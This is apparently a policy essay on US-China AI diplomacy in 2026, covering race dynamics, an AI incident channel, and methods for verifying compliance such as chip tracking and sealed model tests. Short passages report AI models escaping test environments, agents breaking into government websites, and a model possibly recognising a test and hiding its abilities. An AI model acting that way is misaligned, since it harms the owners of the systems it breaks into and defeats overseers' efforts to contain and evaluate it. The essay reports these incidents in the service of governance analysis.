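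At *p* = 0.6 it is an assurance game. Being safe is now the best reply to a safe rival, and being unsafe is still the best reply to an unsafe one. Both players want the safe outcome, but with these numbers each will be safe only if it is at least 68% sure that its rival will be too. If *p* rises to 0.8, 19% is enough.

The change comes at about *p* = 0.51, below which a player gains by being unsafe against a safe rival. Below 0.13 there is no dilemma, because both players do better when both are unsafe. Above 0.92, a player does better by being safe whatever its rival does. These thresholds depend on the invented payoffs, and a larger prize for winning alone would raise the 0.51 threshold.

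The outcome therefore depends on how likely each government thinks unsafe development is to ruin the government that chooses it. If the two governments disagree, the less worried one decides the outcome. Suppose Washington puts this probability, *p*, at 0.3 and Beijing puts it at 0.6. Washington will race, and if Beijing expects this, its best reply is to race as well.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even a very large danger would not stop rival states from racing. If a catastrophe would hit both states equally, it lowers the payoffs for waiting and for racing by the same amount, so both race as if the risk were not there. This holds only when the rival is already racing and a second racer adds nothing to the danger. If the rival is cautious, a state's own decision to race creates the danger, so the risk does not cancel out. The risk of a shared catastrophe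 therefore makes it harder to stop a race that has begun, but it does not give careful states a reason to start one.

### How dangerous do governments think unsafe AI is?

The public evidence increasingly supports a higher *p*, though nobody can quantify it. In 2026 models escaped from test environments and broke into outside systems, in some cases at well-resourced companies that were trying to contain them. These incidents show that developers can lose control of an agent, but not that the loss would be catastrophic, since the companies recovered and kept most of the commercial benefits. The disagreement is mainly about whether these failures will get worse as models get stronger, or whether developers will learn to prevent them first.

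Much of the harm from military systems falls on people outside the state that uses them. The dead in Minab were Iranian children, and the strike did the United States little military harm. A government that counts only its own losses could treat targeting errors as a small *p* and keep racing. It has more reason to worry about friendly fire, accidental escalation or an agent that attacks the government's own networks, so these are more promising subjects for a common standard.

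Leaders' statements suggest that Washington is less worried about AI than Beijing is. President Trump called AI "almost completely good" in Shenzhen, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He later told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). If the prize is large and the danger small, as these remarks imply, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma. The Qiushi essay's warning about human survival describes something closer to an assurance game, but it is uncertain how much the essay reflects what Chinese decision-makers believe.

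### From Beijing to Washington

The United States and China began to test each other's intentions on AI at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would set up a protocol to keep "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists, from exploiting the most powerful models. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, also reported his view that China was interested in talking because the United States was ahead. Newswav's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks* reported that he planned to start from "US best practices, US values" and "roll those out to the world", which would create a common standard in which China had little say.

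The following week, Beijing confirmed that the governments would hold a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026). Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two sides' accounts of the summit and called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". Both governments described the result as stability, but Washington presented it as a set of deals and Beijing presented it as a doctrine.

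On 20 September Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that the proposal left out chip export controls. This omission probably made the proposal easier to discuss, but it also removed the concession that China most wanted. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first session of the AI dialogue during trade talks that week.

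President Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and the governments agreed to continue the dialogue by November and to create a channel for AI incidents. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's account, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives nearly the same terms, so the evidence for these terms is solid. The White House said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement still used "artificial intelligence". The governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

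Neither agreement limits what anyone may build. Before the summit, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

### The November talks

On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest description of the dialogue's possible results. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also warned against "illusions" about their differences.

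Exchanging test methods would be the most direct step yet towards a common standard, and states would give up little competitive advantage by doing it. A laboratory can explain how it checks whether an agent stays within its permissions without revealing how capable its newest agent is. Some methods are more sensitive. A detailed test for hacking ability, for example, would help the other side improve its own hacking models.

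On the same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio was asked whether there had been serious talks on AI safeguards since September. He said there had been conversations at a technical level, "but we don't have anything to announce on it", according to IANS. His answer is compatible with Bessent's remark, since Bessent was describing hopes rather than results.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), a longer account in Chinese, adds that Trump proposed closer cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. Neither account mentions military decisions.

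Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, gives another version from the same interview, that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved.

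The broad version of the rule, which requires a human to take part in every military decision, would ban a drone that picks its own target. Under the narrow version, which covers only the launch of major operations, thousands of such drones could fly in a war that a president had personally decided to start. The strike on Minab would have complied with either version, because a commander made the final decision. The new American doctrine lets AI start an action while a human monitors it, so compliance would depend on whether monitoring counts as taking part.

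VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Bessent may have applied Xi's general phrase about human control to military decisions, or the leaders may have discussed such decisions and Chinese officials chose not to publish that part. China is not known to have denied Bessent's account. According to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, Trump gave a looser account, saying that he and Xi thought it positive to have safeguards "at least on a minimal basis" but had not discussed definitions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it.

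A better-documented precedent is the November 2024 meeting in Lima, where Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their own accounts of the meeting. The affirmation covered a single decision that neither leader wanted to hand to a machine, so neither gave anything up, and outsiders had no way to check compliance. But each government can quote the other's words back to it, whereas China can so far quote only Bessent on the Shenzhen understanding.

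The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether the session took place or produced anything. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the understanding in writing.

### What counts as an incident?

Earlier in 2026, autonomous agents run by OpenAI broke into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that they also got into several American government sites. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche uses the case to explain why a hotline could help. He argues that if such agents entered sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it's unclear how one government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

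If an American company's AI agent got into the control network of a Chinese power company, Chinese defenders would see an intrusion from American servers, and the agent might look like a skilled human team. An American official could call to say it was an accident, but the call alone would prove little, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing.

A useful message would contain something the other side could check. The Americans could list the addresses the agent had used, including some the Chinese had not yet found, and say that the company would shut it down at 14:00. If the traffic then stopped at 14:00, the Chinese would know at least that the caller controlled the agent. If the Americans had called before the Chinese noticed the intrusion, their claim that it was an accident would be even more believable, since an attacker rarely gives away access that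 nobody has discovered. The call still would not prove the claim, because a spy agency might sacrifice one route to protect another.

A channel between governments is of little use if the developer spends a week investigating what its agent has done before telling its own government. The governments would therefore need to set domestic reporting deadlines, and those could be the first binding part of a common standard.

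The definition of an incident matters as much. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether it would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would sit at each end of the channel. If every intrusion involving AI counts, the channel will fill with ordinary cybercrime and with espionage that neither side will discuss honestly. Limiting the definition to a confirmed loss of control may leave the channel unused in the hours when it is most useful, because the developer does not yet know what happened. A workable compromise would require a call when an agent has acted, or may have acted, outside its operator's instructions and has reached a system in the other country. That would cover the power company example but leave out stolen models, for which the governments could agree on a separate procedure.

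Military systems are harder to include in a common standard. An officer who told the other side that an autonomous drone had strayed would reveal where it was and how it had failed. But a weapon going astray is also the incident most likely to start a fight, so each side has a strong reason to want the other to warn it.

The United States and China have also not settled who would answer a call. Bessent and He lead the dialogue because they lead the trade talks, and neither runs a cyber-defence centre with staff on duty at night. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Regular test calls between duty officers would show whether anyone picks up, without revealing secrets.

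### Who wants rules, and who wants to slow down?

The Trump administration objects mainly to central control of AI, not to all rules. In Shenzhen Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would "stifle" the technology. Afterwards he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd. There is a reasonable case against central control. A world body might take years to approve a test for a model that developers replace within months. American companies also face courts and a free press, so an international limit might constrain them more than their Chinese competitors. And if attackers use Chinese models in cyberattacks, as Bessent says, American defenders need good models of their own. These arguments do not apply to sharing a test method, which requires no central authority.

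In May, Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Yeni Safak's *US balancing AI innovation and safety in race with China* reports that in September he told Congress he favoured more open models, so that the large laboratories could not use regulation to shut out competitors. But non-state actors could download open models too. A standard for open release would need China's agreement more than most standards would, because Chinese companies publish so many of these models.

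China has called for human control of AI but has not offered to slow its development. A pause would leave it behind the United States while the chip controls remained in force, and Chinese officials might well see an American request for one as another attempt to contain China. Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that more curbs will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. China would rather give the United Nations the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Safak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Many governments would find this fairer than rules written in Washington. It would also suit China, which has recently formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South.

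Some of the people building these systems want to slow down. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor, though he opposes a general pause. According to VOA, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned the same month against a "handover" of society to AI.

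These employees see the strongest models before anyone else, so their worry is better evidence about *p* than most outside opinion. Their request also fits the prisoner's dilemma, in which a player who cannot safely slow down alone asks for a rule that binds everyone. But a rule written by today's leading companies could protect them from new competitors, and the administration is right to watch for this. The employees have less to gain from such protection, and some could lose money if their companies grew more slowly. The proposal is also weaker if only American laboratories wait. If their lead over China is six months, a 90-day wait would use up half of it, and a second wait would use up the rest unless Chinese laboratories waited too.

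Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thinks Trump finds it easier to approve talks because he is confident in the American lead. Events in 2026 support Chan's view of the treaty. After three summits, the governments have a dialogue and a channel but no published definition, and experts at the wider talks in Geneva have been given two years just to draft rules on autonomous weapons. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University, quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, does not expect summits to change the relationship substantively.

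A common standard could be much narrower than a treaty. A shared test of whether an agent stays within its permissions would help a government protect its own networks even if its rival never ran the test, so neither side would need to trust the other to benefit. A limit on the speed of development, by contrast, would help only if both sides kept to it, and each would need to know that the other was complying.

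## Could compliance be checked inside secret programmes?

How much a rival can find out depends on what the standard requires. A standard for state-backed AI might require governments to declare large training runs, test systems before fielding them, field only those that pass, have a human approve each strike, and report serious incidents. The table shows how much of this another state could see unaided, and what else it would need.

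| Requirement | What a rival can see unaided | What it would need to be sure |
|---|---|---|
| Declare any training run above a set size | Large data centres and their power supply, but not what the chips compute | Records of the chips' work, and evidence that no other site exists |
| Test each system before fielding it | Perhaps some activity at a test range | Dated test records and interviews with the testers |
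| Field only systems that passed | Nothing | The result, and proof that the tested version is the fielded one |
| Have a human approve each strike | The strike, which looks the same either way | Approval logs that the state cannot rewrite |
| Report serious incidents | Incidents that reach the rival's own territory or networks | Internal logs, or someone willing to talk |

Large training runs are the easiest to see, because they need buildings, chips and a lot of electricity. The duties that matter most for military AI, such as testing a targeting system or having an officer check its output, leave almost no trace that an outsider can find.

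### Why missiles are easier to inspect

A 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026). No comparable measurement of a model's weights shows whether it will obey an order to hold fire. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors in a data centre would also find no physical trace distinguishing a permitted computation from a prohibited one.

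Software also costs almost nothing to copy, so a state that hid one copy of a banned model could install it on every drone it owned. By contrast, New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers, so hiding one more would have gained a cheater very little.

Software settings can change in seconds. Suppose a treaty requires an officer to approve each target, and a drone enforces this through one line in a settings file. An inspector could find the requirement switched on, and the operator could switch it off a minute later. Adding warheads to a missile, by contrast, takes longer and needs a crew and a crane.

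Inspection can also give away secrets. The same cluster of chips may train a commercial chatbot and analyse satellite images for the army, so records of its work would reveal both. An inspector with full access to a targeting model could copy it, or learn which camouflage defeats it. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* compares this to the 1963 dispute over a complete ban on nuclear tests, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. The treaty the two governments signed that year did not ban underground tests.

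### Counting chips and data centres

Checks could start with the hardware. Each state would declare its AI chips and their locations, and manufacturers would report each new chip's movements from the factory to the data centre. Inspectors would compare these records with what they find, and satellite images would be used to search for undeclared sites.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that states could already track new chips, because one company makes nearly all the advanced ones and three supply their memory. Chips already sold are harder to find. The paper cites the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner but located the buildings housing only 15% of them. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies can probably do better.

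Satellites reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. If each chip manages 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, a site with 10,000 chips would complete 10^26 operations in about 290 days. An American executive order, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above that size. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then after two years the same site could train an equally able model in about a month. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of a verification regime to fail.

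Counting chips does little to help check a drone's target detector, because an army can train the detector on a small cluster and run it on a single chip.

### Recording what the chips do

A state can break the rules in a data centre that other states know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six layers of checks that states could build. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others are national intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews with staff. The paper covers only activities that use thousands of chips for months.

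Features built into a chip can keep a signed record of the software it runs. This could give the most precise evidence, but the inspecting state has to trust whoever made the chip. According to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026), China distrusts Western verification technology and points to a 2025 dispute over Nvidia, which began when American lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely.

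A separate device would avoid some of that problem, because both sides could inspect it before it is installed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes one, though so far only as a schematic design. The device would record a fingerprint of the data entering and leaving the cluster, and the operator would declare which computation produced that data. Inspectors would then choose a few stretches of the computation at random, have a trusted computer repeat them, and compare the results.

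An operator might also do secret work that never enters the record. Power meters could in theory reveal it, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone limit hidden computing only weakly when the operator is trying to cheat. The meters could also raise false alarms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a climate simulation can look like AI training, and that nobody has published how often the two would be confused in power readings.

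There has been more progress on proving which model gave an answer. Evaluators normally can't tell whether the model an operator later serves to customers is the one they tested. In November 2026 Anthropic and its partners released FlashProve, a prototype that attaches a mathematical proof to a reply while keeping the model's weights secret. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), checking a proof takes about 17 seconds, but making one takes roughly 72 times as much chip time as an ordinary reply.

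Proving every reply would therefore take too much computing, but the operator could prove a sample. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add about 7% to the operator's computing. If the operator secretly used another model for 1% of replies, proofs of 299 randomly chosen replies would have a 95% chance of exposing it. The inspectors would have to choose the replies after the operator had sent them, so they would need a record of all the replies. A company might agree to that, but an army is unlikely to give a rival such a record from its targeting system.

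*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative, judged that states could not yet check compliance with rules on data-centre computing but probably could after five years of serious effort. States do not seem to have begun that effort. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (December 2026), David (in Somerville) still considered the technical tools unready for use. He says he is not an expert, but Baker and colleagues had also expected that cheaters could get round the technical layers until research made substantial progress.

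### Testing a model without seeing it

To check that a model passed a test, a rival does not need to see the model. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both states build and guard. The method has five steps:

1. While the model runs in its owner's data centre, the equipment there produces a "commitment", a short string of characters that matches only that exact data.
2. The owner sends the encrypted model to the neutral centre, which uses the commitment to confirm that it is the same model.
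3. The other state sends its secret test questions.
4. The centre runs the test without showing either side the other's material.
5. It releases only the result the states agreed on, such as "pass", and deletes the rest.

Some leading chips already have the security features such a centre would need, but no two rival states are known to have built one. It would be a very attractive target for spies because it would hold both the models and the tests.

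Even one-word results can leak secrets if there are enough of them. A tester could include a question that the model can answer only if its training data contained a particular radar's frequency. From one hundred such questions, each marked pass or fail, the tester could learn a good deal about the data. The model's owner would therefore want to check the questions beforehand, but could then train the model to pass them. Reporting only an agreed total score would leak less than reporting separate marks. A model might also recognise the test and hide what it can do.

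Harack and colleagues are much less hopeful about weapons than about data centres. They rate the verifiability of rules for AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years' work. The weapons move around, armies keep their details secret, and a test of the model would not show how soldiers had set up the weapon in the field.

### Spot checks, whistleblowers and spies

The older methods need no new technology. A state can declare what it has tested and let inspectors examine some of the records. Suppose an army claims to have tested 100 systems but tested only 95 and forged the other five records. Inspectors who examine ten records at random have about a 42% chance of picking at least one forgery. If the army skipped only one test, their chance is 10%. They also have to recognise the record as forged, and they cannot pick a system that the army left off the list.

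Whistleblowers can reveal what the list omits. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes nearly ready for use, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If 200 people know and each has an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it, there is a 63% chance that somebody will. With 20 people, the chance is under 10%. Hiding a huge training run may take hundreds of engineers, but a few officers can skip a test. Those officers would also risk prison for telling a foreign inspector about a classified weapon. Interviews with staff have the same problem, and inspectors must also be able to tell when someone is lying.

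National intelligence agencies already operate without the target state's permission and can gather information on programmes that no treaty covers. However, other states cannot easily check their claims. An agency may also keep quiet about a violation, because publishing the evidence could expose an agent or a hacked network.

### When would a state decide not to cheat?

A state that weighs gains against penalties is deterred from cheating when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is greater than the gain. If the gain is 10 and the penalty is 50, the chance of detection must exceed 20%.

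Even that low figure may be out of reach because, as Baker and colleagues note, a state trying to avoid detection would exploit the weakest check. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations in declared data centres but only 5% of those in hidden ones, a careful cheater would build a hidden one. The expected penalty would then be 2.5, far less than the gain of 10. Spending more on inspections of declared sites would not change this.

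The simple condition also assumes that punishment always follows detection. The table drops that assumption.

| Gain from cheating | Penalty | Chance of punishment after detection | Detection chance must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 100% | 20% |
| 10 | 50 | 50% | 40% |
| 10 | 50 | 20% | 100%, so deterrence fails |
| 1 | 50 | 100% | 2% |
| 1 | 50 | 20% | 10% |

For a major power, the chance of punishment is the hardest factor to increase. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civilian nuclear programmes, cannot punish anyone. Baker and colleagues describe how it refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto the council's sanctions, so none of them needs to fear being sanctioned by it.

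Other penalties are weaker. Russia lost its seat on the executive council of the chemical weapons treaty in 2023, after several governments had accused it of using nerve agents against its opponents. The loss was embarrassing but probably mattered little to a government already at war and under sanctions. Trade sanctions can do more harm, though sanctions on China or the United States would also hurt whoever imposed them.

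The most believable penalty is that the other side stops complying too. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, the United States stopped sharing its own data in response. This penalty needs no court or vote, but a state that cheats can lose no more than the benefits of the agreement.

Hardware could in theory impose a penalty automatically. Under a proposal called Plan A, described in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, governments would register and inspect AI chips, and either the United States or China could eventually stop the chips from working at any time. This would make punishment fast and nearly certain. It would also let either government disable the other's data centres in a crisis, so no defence ministry is likely to allow it on chips its forces depend on. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to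 approve such actions, but if the accused state is one of them, it again has a veto.

### What older treaties could reach

Governments have accepted inspections of very dangerous weapons before. Three of their agreements differ mainly in whether inspectors could enter military sites.

| Regime | What inspectors can reach | Main gap | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Nuclear material in states without nuclear weapons; civilian sites that the weapon states choose to offer | The military programmes of the five recognised weapon states | In force |
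| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declared sites and, on a member's challenge, any other site in a member state | States outside the treaty | In force, but no member is known to have used a challenge inspection |
| New START | Deployed long-range missiles and bombers, at up to 18 inspections a year | Shorter-range weapons and stored warheads | Expired in February 2026 |

A testing standard modelled on nuclear safeguards would leave out the major powers' military systems, as the civil aviation treaty does. The major powers would find it the easiest of the three to accept, but it would not cover the tests that matter most for state-backed programmes.

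The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members much stronger powers on paper. A member can demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, and the accused state cannot refuse. Nobody has done so in almost 30 years, which suggests that accusing another government is diplomatically risky, especially if the inspectors then find nothing. A testing standard should therefore include a quota of routine inspections that nobody has to justify.

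The convention's protections for secrets would also work badly for AI. During a challenge inspection, the host can cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers. Inspectors can still look for nerve gas under those conditions, but in an AI inspection the evidence would be on the computers.

New START is the most encouraging precedent, because the two rivals let each other's inspectors into working missile bases. Inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, which the host had covered to hide their design. A sealed AI test similarly reveals only the agreed fact. But inspectors could count the covered warheads themselves, whereas in a sealed test they have to trust the computer that reports the result.

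These inspections were also easily disrupted. They stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia later refused to readmit American inspectors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The counting method still worked, and the obstacle was political. On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits on weapons, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports. If states no longer inspect missiles, which they know how to count, they are unlikely to start inspecting the software that controls them.

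### A modest agreement

An agreement would probably be easiest to check if states had to give notice of what they were building but faced no limits on it. War on the Rocks examines a case in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size in advance. National laws would require laboratories and cloud companies to keep records that nobody can secretly alter. A joint office would compare these records with chip inventories and could ask for access if something looked wrong.

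The evidence suggests that the agreement should cover data centres above 10 megawatts, since smaller ones are hard to find, and include a fixed number of inspections each year. Because the agreement would not restrict what anyone builds, a state would gain less by cheating. If hiding a training run is worth 1 instead of 10, a detection chance just above 10% is enough to deter it, even if only one in five detections leads to punishment.

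Such an agreement would not show whether anyone had tested a weapon. States could add a small step that uses the same commitments as the sealed test. Before fielding a military AI system, an army would record its test plan and results and give the other side only a commitment to that record, which would reveal none of its content. If a drone later strayed across a border, the army could disclose the record and prove that it was written before the drone was fielded and had not been changed since. The record might still describe a poor test or a fictional one, but an army that could not produce one would struggle to claim that it had followed the standard.

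The most serious objection is to the declarations of training runs. War on the Rocks argues that the state in the lead has little reason to declare its runs if it thinks a large enough lead could become permanent, because each declaration would help its rival catch up. The records could also reveal how fast its laboratories work and how reliable its computers are, and the rival could store them to analyse later with better AI. Delaying the declarations or making them vaguer would protect these secrets, but would also make the declarations less useful as warnings.

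This objection is strong for the United States while it leads, but weaker if Washington expects China to catch up anyway. The objection applies much less to the test records, because an unopened commitment does not show how good a system is. The number of commitments would reveal roughly how many systems an army was fielding, which some armies would consider too much to disclose. But two rivals could try this with a few types of drone before either had to open a data centre.
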